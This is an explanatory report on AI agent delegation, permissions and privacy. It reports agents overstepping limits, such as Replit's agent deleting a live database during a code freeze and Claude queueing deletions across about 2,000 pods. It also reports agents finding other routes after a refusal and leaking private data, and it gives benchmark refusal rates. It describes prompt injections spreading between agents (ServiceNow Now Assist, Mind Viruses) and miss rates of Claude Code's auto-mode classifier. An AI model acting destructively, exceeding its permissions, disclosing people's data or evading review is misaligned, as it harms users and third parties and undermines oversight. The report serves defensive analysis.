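With Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, one agent can assign a task to another. The Agentic AI Foundation reduces the protocol to four objects:

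- An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
- A Message carries text, files, links or structured data.
- A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history.
- An Artifact is what the task produces.

Suppose the manager's assistant delegates background research to an agent run by a market-research company:

```
Assistant       → research agent   request for its Agent Card
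Research agent  → assistant        Agent Card
Assistant       → research agent   message: research Halden Foods
Research agent  → assistant        task 58: working
Research agent  → (not visible)    its own tools, models and agents
Research agent  → assistant        task 58: completed, report attached
```

The A2A protocol treats the research agent as opaque. The assistant receives the agent's card, the state of the task and the finished report, but cannot see which tools or model the agent used. A2A's specification presents this as a way for agents from different companies to cooperate without access to each other's internal state. As a result, the manager also cannot tell whether the research agent passed the task to other agents.

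The three arrangements differ in what passes between the parties:

| | Private model call | Sampling | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Data the server chooses to send | The server's prompt, plus any context the host adds | The task and its attachments |
| Instructions | The server's operator writes them | The server writes them, and the host may change them | The assistant states a goal, and the other agent decides how to reach it |
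| Authority | The server's API key for the model | Use of the host's model | Whatever access the assistant passes on |
| Cost | The server's operator pays | The host or user pays | The other agent's operator pays the running costs and may charge for the work |
| Retention | Set by the server's operator and its provider | Set by the host's provider, while the server may keep its own copy | Set by the other agent's operator and its suppliers |

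Authority is the least settled of these for A2A. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A version 1.0.1 deliberately leaves open what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents, wants permissions tied to a task instead of an agent. Such a permission would let the research agent read the Halden Foods record for task 58 but not for its next task.

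### The ServiceNow demonstration

When one agent passes a task to another, it can also pass on a prompt injection. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this in 2025 with Now Assist, a set of AI agents in ServiceNow's workplace software.

Now Assist agents could recruit each other for tasks they could not complete alone. By default, agents on the same channel joined one team and could discover each other. Costello set up an agent that read and categorized support tickets and another that could read, create and change records. He used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's to submit a ticket containing an injection.

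When an administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it called the record-keeping agent, which read a ticket Costello's account could not open and copied its contents into the ticket he had submitted. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data to an outside address.

Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, because Now Assist agents normally use the rights of whoever starts the interaction. The recruited agent had more powerful tools but no additional rights. A permission limited to the ticket being processed would have blocked the copying.

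ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". This does little to excuse the defaults, since an administrator could unknowingly put agents with very different abilities in the same team.

The attack works only if the agents can use their tools without asking the user. AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring agents, recommends having people supervise tools that change records or send email, and putting agents with different jobs on separate teams. Its account does not include a success rate. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

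Agents can pass on an injection without a discovery feature or a shared protocol. In the Thursday example, the assistant copied part of a customer's complaint into issue 212. If the copied part contained an injection, a programmer's agent with permission to change the company's code could read it later. The NSA warns about this kind of chain, in which one agent's output becomes another's input without anyone checking it.

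### Injections that spread between agents

An injection can also instruct an agent to pass it on. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes two demonstrations from 2024. In Prompt Infection, a compromised agent copied a malicious prompt to other agents. The Agent Smith attack spread through images and agents' memories. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well such injections survive repeated copying.

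In *Mind Viruses* (2026), each agent had its own files, and the researchers cleared its conversation between sessions, so an infection could last only if the agent wrote it down. The researchers paired an infected agent with uninfected ones, let each pair exchange messages, and used the newly infected agents to continue the chain. A language model judged the initially uninfected agents' files and counted an agent as infected only if its files contained both most of the idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session.

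In one example, the infection rate at the third step of the chain was about 16%. If an infected agent meets *m* uninfected agents and each meeting has a 16% chance of passing on the infection, it infects 0.16*m* others on average. It would have to meet at least seven for the infection to grow, and more if the rate kept falling with each step.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied agents that infected each other through shared material. In the larger runs, the researchers gave infected material to three randomly chosen agents in a group of 30, then simulated the group for up to 60 time steps. They ran each model on three groups, for 12 runs in total. Agents infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, enough for the infection to grow at first. The average fell below one as the number of uninfected agents shrank.

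The infection spread steadily, at about one new case every two time steps, because agents could catch it only by encountering infected material. The most prolific 20% of infected agents caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% infected no others. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, so a company with limited resources might start by checking the most widely read documents.

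Agents copied the attacker's goal more reliably than the instruction to spread it. In a separate set of test groups, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate of infection with the goal was 0.98, but its rate of full infection was 0.71 because agents often reworded the instruction. A filter that looks for the original wording could therefore miss agents that are still pursuing the attacker's goal.

Both studies are good evidence that injections can spread among current agents, but the rates of spread they report depend on how often the simulated agents meet and what they read. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found large differences even between its own simulated groups, so neither study can predict how far an injection would spread in a real company.

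### Delegation chains and token exchange

A delegation chain runs from a user through an assistant to further models or agents, each acting for the one before. To limit the damage a misled agent can do, the authority should shrink, or at least not grow, at each step:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Here A₀ is what the user may do, A₁ is what the assistant may do for the user, and A₂ is what the next agent may do. The symbol ⊇ means that each set contains the one after it.

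Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another. It can produce such a chain, as in this example with the research agent:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server the manager's token and a token that identifies the assistant. It requests permission only to read the Halden Foods record.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens against its rules and issues a narrower, short-lived one.
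3. The assistant passes this token to the research agent, which is allowed to exchange it for its own.
4. The research agent presents the final token to the customer database, which checks the scope.

The main contents of the final token could look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "sales-manager",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "read:customer:C-1187",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
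    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` identifies the agent making the request, and the inner `act` identifies the agent before it in the chain. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the manager, so nothing in the token shows the database that an agent made the request.

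Token exchange makes narrower permissions possible but doesn't require them. An authorization server with loose rules can issue the research agent a token as broad as the manager's. The delegation record can also be wrong. If a server checks the manager's and agent's tokens separately, a compromised agent may be able to combine tokens from two different jobs and obtain a record of a delegation that never happened.

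Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain across several exchanges. They propose six sets of rules that disclose different amounts of the chain. A full record helps investigators, but it can also reveal to each supplier which other companies are involved. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds a similar gap when agents act for users across several organizations, because existing standards describe the relationship inconsistently. Both proposals are Internet-Drafts and could be revised or abandoned before they become standards.

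In the ServiceNow demonstration, a token limited to the submitted ticket would have stopped the record-keeping agent from reading the other ticket. But a narrow token controls only what an agent can access, and the text it returns may still be false or contain injected instructions. The outside model that summarized the Halden Foods notes needed no token for any of the manager's accounts, but its summary still goes to an assistant that can edit customer records and file issues in twelve repositories.

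## What a user's approval covers

Many hosts let the user allow or refuse a tool call before it runs, even if the access token already permits it. An approval can cover a whole connection, one type of action or one specific call. People often give broad approval to avoid repeated prompts.

### Four ways to agree to issue 212

| Approval | What the manager agrees to | Duration | What it leaves open |
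|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | The assistant may use the repository service within the token's scopes | Until the manager revokes it | Every individual action |
| Kind of action | The assistant may call `create_issue` without asking | A session or longer | Which repository, and what text |
| Plan | The assistant will read the calendar, look up the customer and file an issue | One task | The exact arguments |
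| Exact call | The assistant may create an issue with this title in this repository | Once | What the tool server does with the call |

The coding assistants Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

Most systems classify actions by the tool, its arguments or the resource it affects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants instead set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day. Such rules are closer to what the user cares about, because the same `create_issue` call can leave a note for colleagues in a private repository or publish a customer's complaint in a public one. To apply these rules, the software has to predict the consequence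 of each call correctly.

To judge an exact call, the manager needs to know where data is going, which data is leaving, whether the action can be undone and what the model read beforehand. If the repository were public, an informative prompt might look like this:

```
Create an issue in the repository "exports"
Who can read it:  anyone on the internet
Text:             Export fails above 10,000 rows (Halden Foods)
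Data taken from:  customer database, record C-1187
Undo:             you can delete the issue, but people may have read it
Model has read:   your request, a calendar entry,
                  a complaint written by someone outside the company
```

The last item is the hardest to get right because the host can list what the model had read but cannot identify which sentence led to the call.

Broader approvals require other information. Before connecting a tool server, the manager needs to know who operates it and what the token permits. Before clicking "always allow", the manager would have to imagine the worst call the approval covers, but the screen usually shows a harmless one.

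### The case for approval

The argument that human approval makes tool access safe has four premises:

1. The host shows the user the real action before it happens.
2. The user understands what the action will do.
3. The user has the time and attention to judge it.
4. The approved thing does not change afterwards.

If all four hold, a harmful action can happen only when the user knowingly allows it.

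Anthropic relied on this reasoning in April 2026. OX Security had found that MCP's official code would run any operating-system command entered to start a local tool server, even if no server started. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic as replying that the behavior was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change".

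Relying on the user's approval is reasonable for a programmer working on a laptop, provided the programmer sees the command. According to the security vendor Penligent, MCP's official guidance recommends showing the full command with a warning that it will run code on the user's system. Approval doesn't protect a public web service that lets visitors configure tool servers, because the user who gives permission may be the attacker. OX Security says it ran commands on six companies' live services.

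### What people see before they click

Some approval prompts request permission for an action without giving any context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus as examples. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

A user can see a complete command and still know little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the file contains. The sample includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often such prompts lead to harm.

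An approval prompt can also omit a later step. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a calendar assistant whose user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease. The appointment clashes with a meeting, so the assistant asks whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The assistant then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment, without first showing the user the email.

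A user who refuses one command may soon see a different command with the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another approach after a refusal, and that an agent can exceed its task while staying within its permissions.

### Approval rates and fatigue

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

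Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject, and takes the difference as a sign that people read plans more closely. That may well be true, but users can also reject a harmless plan because another approach seems better, and they rarely have a similar reason to refuse a command that lists files.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

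The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Part of the drop over time may also have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic paid for the study and used it to promote an alternative to manual approval. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but manual approval would look dependable only if that figure were wrong by a very large margin.

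In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers can review finished code when it suits them, but a permission prompt stops the work until someone answers it.

Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing the danger evidently isn't enough to keep people attentive, although the difference may arise because heavy users both hear of more incidents and answer more approval prompts. The sample was not representative, and the developers described their own behaviour.

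Many users turn off permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had chosen automatic approval in 80 of the 105 reports that involved user review. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against inferring a user's preferences from repeated clicks on "allow", because the clicks may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

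### Automatic approval and its two kinds of error

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model review the assistant's actions. The company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow.

Anthropic describes three levels of checking. Tools that only read or search files run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, and the user can review them later through version control, which records successive versions of the files. The reviewing model, a classifier, checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

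The classifier sees the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the assistant's own explanations. An injection in a tool result therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the assistant's explanations cannot influence its decision. If the classifier blocks a call, the assistant receives the refusal and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the host prompts the user.

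A classifier can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Auto mode's quick first stage, which leans towards blocking, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's first published test and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

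The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. If 9 of the 52 were missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history, but the classifier may treat the request as consent to do so.

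Outside tests of the classifier found very different miss rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic worked with, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an independent stress test found a miss rate of 81% across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the actions in that test were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

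| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% | – |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% | – |
| Auto mode, first published test | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Auto mode, first published test | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4% of the same calls |
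| Auto mode, after strengthening | Apollo Research's attacks | 7% | – |
| Auto mode, independent stress test | 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% | – |

In the first two rows, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would therefore have caught 6 of its 116 misses, or about 5%. But these commands were designed to be clearly dangerous. The stress test suggests that auto mode does much worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. An attentive user has an advantage in those cases because they know what they meant.

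Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work. A model also did the grading.

Auto mode interrupts users far less than approval prompts do. When users approve 97% of prompts, only 3 in 100 interruptions change what happens. Auto mode wrongly blocks about one in 250 harmless calls, and the assistant can usually try again without involving the user. Auto mode is clearly an improvement for people who would otherwise switch the checks off. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes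 changes to live systems themselves.

### The postmark-mcp package

On 17 September 2025, a developer released version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, a tool server for sending email through the service Postmark. The previous 15 versions had worked properly. The new one added a line that blind-copied every email to the developer's own server, according to the security company Koi, which discovered it.

A user who had read every tool call in full would still have missed the change, because the assistant's call named the intended recipient and the tool server added a hidden one afterwards. The approval covered what the host sent to the server and did not extend to the theft that happened inside it.

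Postmark's *Security Alert* calls the package an impersonation and says the company had not published its own tool server on npm, the public library where users found the package. Koi says the developer had copied the code from Postmark's genuine project. He deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already on users' machines kept working.

The change to the package is well documented, but the number of victims is uncertain. Koi guessed from a figure of 1,500 downloads a week that 300 organizations used the package and that it was collecting 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, which fits Koi's weekly figure only if nearly all of them came within about a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports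 that Koi published its findings on 25 September, so the malicious version had been available for eight days by then.

### Always-Allow and abandoned domains

An approval can also cover more than the user intended even if nobody alters the software. OX Security demonstrated this in its 2026 report *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (2026). In Claude Code, a malicious tool server requested a harmless file, and the user clicked "always allow". The server then requested and received sensitive files without another prompt, including `.env`, where programs often keep passwords and keys.

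According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that the permission works as documented and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. The reply is consistent, but the user still sees a prompt that shows one file, and approving it grants access to others. OX ran the test with Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024. A newer model might refuse the second request, though the permission would still allow it.

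Someone else can take over the address of a server that a user has approved. In *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, writes that 2.3% (about 117) of the 5,095 server addresses OX checked no longer worked. Six used expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer would receive requests from every assistant still configured to call the old server, including any data and credentials in them.

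Six addresses in 5,095 is a small number, and OX doesn't claim that an attacker has bought one. But buying a domain takes no technical skill, and users who approved the old server would see no new consent screen.

### Pinning, signing and renewed consent

Version pinning makes a computer install one exact version of a package and ignore later ones. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies. But pinning also blocks fixes, such as the security update to the WhatsApp tool server. It doesn't protect against changes to a server that runs on somebody else's machine, because the operator can change the code at any time. Siman Tov Bustan points out that such a server may run entirely different code from that in its public repository.

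With code signing, a publisher attaches a digital signature that others can verify. Hosts that accepted only packages signed with Postmark's key would have rejected the impostor from the start. But version 1.0.16 would have passed if hosts had accepted the developer's own key, because the same developer published it.

A host can also store a fingerprint of each tool description and ask for consent again when the description changes. This would catch a switch like the one in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack, but it would miss postmark-mcp, which could change what it did with an email without changing its description. Each new request adds to the prompts that users have stopped reading, so a host should ask again only for significant changes.

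An expired domain that someone else has bought calls for a different check, because an ordinary secure connection confirms only that the host has reached the domain's current owner. Adobe suggests certificate pinning for high-risk work, in which the host accepts only a certificate it already knows. The host would then reject the buyer's new certificate, but it would also reject a legitimate replacement until somebody updated the host.

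Companies can make some of these decisions for individual users. Adobe recommends a fixed list of servers that developers or administrators have reviewed, and Microsoft keeps a catalogue of trusted servers for its own staff and monitors them for changes. A specialist has more time to review a server than an employee facing a prompt, but the review goes out of date as the server changes.

### Deletion by mistake

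In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's programming agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but this instruction was only text in the model's context, and no software enforced it. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback function recovered it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

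In August 2026, Anthropic described a near miss at the company. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together in a data centre) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands. In an earlier accident at Anthropic, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared repository. Both accounts come from the company, which published the near miss to promote auto mode, but they still show that an assistant can take destructive action with no attacker present.

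Confirmation tries to prevent an accident, whereas a backup reduces its cost. Suppose an assistant attempts a harmful deletion with probability p, a reviewer stops a fraction c of such attempts, and a backup recovers a fraction r of the loss L. The expected loss is

p × (1 − c) × (1 − r) × L

If reviewers perform as Anthropic's testers did, confirmation removes about 13.6% of the expected loss. A backup that recovers 90% of the data removes 90% of the loss, however tired the user is. The backup has to be stored where the assistant can't delete it, since an assistant that can delete a database may be able to delete its copies too.

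Similarly, version control cannot restore work that nobody has saved to it, so Anthropic now gives its classifier the repository's current status before any command that could discard unsaved changes.

A preview raises c by showing the effect of an action instead of the command. Users can judge a list of the 14 branches that a command would delete much more easily than the pattern that selects them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that products use their most informative previews for file edits, which version control can often undo, while the usual prompt for a shell command is still a single line.

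None of this can recover a secret once an email has reached the wrong person (r is close to zero), so the protection has to come before the action. Doshi and colleagues propose software that blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and requests confirmation only for ambiguous or high-stakes ones. Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked about granting agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

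Under such a scheme, the sales manager would not see a prompt when the assistant read the calendar, but would see one before it published Halden Foods' name. The host would first have to determine whether the repository was public.

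## Personal data and people who never agreed

An assistant with live access reads about many people who have never used it, such as colleagues in a shared calendar and customers in a database. The sales manager sees a permission prompt before the assistant publishes the name of Halden Foods, a customer, but the manager cannot consent for the customer or for the other people in those records.

An assistant can misuse information that was never secret and that it had full permission to read. A use is appropriate when it fits the reasons people had for sharing the information.

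### A medical appointment in a public issue

Suppose a programmer named Jonas is repairing Halden Foods' failed export. He has entered "cardiology, 9–12" in a team calendar so that nobody books him for a meeting. The sales manager, who can also read that calendar, asks the assistant to find out why the repair is late and to update issue 212, which is in a public repository. The assistant checks the calendar and comments on the issue that the repair will arrive on Friday because Jonas has a cardiology appointment.

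Most people would object to the comment, even though no attacker took part and no access control failed. The manager may read the calendar and comment on issues, and the tokens cover both actions. The appointment also wasn't a secret within the team.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains the objection. It holds that people share information within social settings that have their own norms, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who may be happy to share medical data with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the five elements that describe a flow: its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", meaning the terms under which the information passes.

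| Element | Team calendar | Public issue |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Jonas | Jonas |
| Sender | Jonas | The assistant, for the manager |
| Recipient | The team and the manager | Anyone on the internet |
| Type of information | A medical appointment | A medical appointment |
| Terms | Colleagues use it to plan around his absence | None that Jonas accepted |

The decisive change is the recipient. The sender changed too, but few people would mind if the manager mentioned the appointment to someone else on the team. Publishing the information also broke the terms on which it was shared, because strangers reading the issue have no meetings to plan around Jonas.

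Changing the type of information would have fixed the flow, since "Expected on Friday" tells the same public everything it needs to know. The calendar service could not have enforced this change, because it controls who reads an entry but not what a reader does with it later. Labelling each item "private" or "not private" would not work either, because the same item can be appropriate to share with a family group but not with a colleague, as Goel and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Capable but Careless*.

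The theory depends on someone knowing the norms, and people disagree about them. In *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a human reviewer checked 157 items that a language model had marked as protected and agreed on 94.3% of them. In one of the disagreements, the reviewer thought hotel staff could reasonably learn some of a guest's preferences. Norms also vary between workplaces, and some teams discuss hospital visits openly. Few workplaces have had time to develop norms about what an assistant may repeat from a calendar.

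### Tests of over-disclosure

Researchers test this behaviour by giving an assistant a task and a collection of private information, only some of which is needed for the task, and checking what it sends. An assistant that refuses every task leaks nothing, so the 2024 benchmark PrivacyLens also measures the leakage rate among helpful responses alone, as *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

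*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), an early test, came close to Jonas's case. It gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and the code-hosting system GitLab. In one task, an agent had to comment on proposed code after reading a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent approved the code and disclosed the absence. Of the 16 tasks that involved creating an issue, 14 produced a leak with at least one model. The models, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now obsolete.

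The same study concludes that models seem more careful about privacy when asked about it than when acting. This is true of GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% on privacy when asked and 63.8% when acting. But the study's comparison appears to use task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. By the privacy scores in the main results, both Llama models were more careful when acting than when asked.

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models. The rates below are the share of tasks in which the assistant disclosed at least one thing it should have withheld.

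| Test | Tasks | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, April | 125 workplace tasks with simulated tools | 15.8%, DeepSeek-R1 | 50.9%, Grok-3 |
| Goel and Gurevych, June | 117 tasks across six personal apps | 13.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Guo and colleagues, October | 936 tasks across 11 apps | 32.5%, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 94.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash |

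A model can have a low leak rate because it withholds needed information or refuses tasks, rather than because it has good judgment. DeepSeek-R1 passed on only 53% of the information its recipients needed. In Goel and Gurevych's test, GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all tasks, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7%, so its low leak rate reflects restraint.

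Even Opus 4.7 made mistakes that a considerate person would probably avoid. In a further test, where it had to operate the apps itself, a user asked it to check a to-do list and send Nora a status update with the remaining items. Opus sent all 12, including reminders about the vet and the dry-cleaner. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for their manager's peer.

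None of these percentages estimates how often assistants leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych used software to search for scenarios in which other models completed the task and leaked. Guo and colleagues rewrote requests to encourage over-disclosure, then kept only the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. In one of these tasks, the request was for a complete email that kept the original wording on anything affecting a candidate's standing. GPT-6 Astra sent a hiring manager an applicant's criminal record, a mistake a human assistant might also have made.

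The comparisons between models and hosts are more useful. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw, another agent program. When the researchers ran each task five times in Claude Code, at least one run leaked in 46.0% of tasks. If every run had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking, that figure would have been about 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in certain tasks. A company could find many of its own problem tasks by testing each task a few times.

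The agents leaked familiar kinds of sensitive data less often than everyday details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also leaked medical conditions relatively rarely, but calendars were the source that leaked most on average. A model might treat "cardiology" as sensitive and still repeat an entry that gives only a doctor's name.

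### Sensitive conclusions from harmless facts

An assistant can also infer and disclose something that isn't stated in any of the records it reads. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for help with an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

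The researchers built 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind. In each, the tool results together supported a sensitive conclusion that no single result supported and that the task didn't require. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of tasks on average. The rate was 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results and 93.4% when it depended on five.

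The tasks required the same tool results that revealed the conclusion, which makes disclosure more likely than in a typical request. The researchers also state that their rates do not estimate how often disclosure happens in real use. But the experiment shows a weakness in permissions that cover one tool at a time. An administrator who reviews the calendar, contacts and expense records separately may find nothing sensitive in any of them.

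### The effect of privacy instructions

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to disclose only what the task needs. Its measured effect varies widely.

| Test | Models | Leakage without instruction | With instruction | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | Completion fell from 45.5% to 41.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 27.8% | 21.3% | Needed content delivered fell from 93.0% to 81.0% |
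| Goel and Gurevych | Average of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.7% of attempted tasks | 16.2% | Completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Average of four models with reasoning on | 81.4% | 69.8% | Completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2% |

Goel and Gurevych's instruction made the model name the recipient, and what that recipient should receive, before writing anything. Completion may have risen because this also clarifies what to include. But when Fu and colleagues tried a similar instruction on GPT-5, violations fell only to 22.1%. Their simulated documents mixed sensitive and necessary material, while many of Goel and Gurevych's leaks were separate items in a list, which are probably easier to leave out than a fact within a paragraph.

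The user's request also affects how much a model leaks. GPT-5 leaked more when Fu and colleagues' simulated users stressed thoroughness. When the users also listed sources to consult, the violation rate nearly doubled, and the model delivered less of the information the recipient needed.

Checking the message afterwards worked less well. When Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private details from finished messages, leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of all tasks, but completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter also removed details the recipient needed. Instructing the assistant is therefore worthwhile, but a company that needs a guarantee has to keep unnecessary data out of the assistant's context.

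### Applying the GDPR to Jonas's appointment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's data-protection law, and Britain has a closely related version. Both protect Jonas whether or not he has ever used an AI assistant.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its early views on AI agents on 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The ICO states that organizations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It warns against systems that have no clear purpose or that connect to databases they don't need for their tasks. The ICO says the report is not guidance, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes. Another legal blog, Data Protection Report (2026), adds that the report prescribes no detailed remedies, so it is useful for understanding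 the regulator's concerns but settles few disputes.

**Controller and processor.** The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Jonas's employer is the controller for the team calendar and for the manager's use of it at work. The assistant's provider is normally a processor if it follows the employer's instructions under a business contract. If the provider also uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as training models, it becomes a controller for that use.

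A processor needs the controller's written authorization to bring in another processor. If the company behind the customer database acts as a processor, it would need this authorization before sending call notes to an outside model. The ICO lists the allocation of these roles along the supply chain among the new risks of agents. The roles are hardest to assign when an agent, during a turn, chooses a service that nobody had considered in advance.

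The principle of purpose limitation requires an organization to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. The team calendar exists to coordinate work. Telling the public about a programmer's heart appointment is very hard to reconcile with that purpose, even though the manager's aim of explaining a delay was ordinary business.

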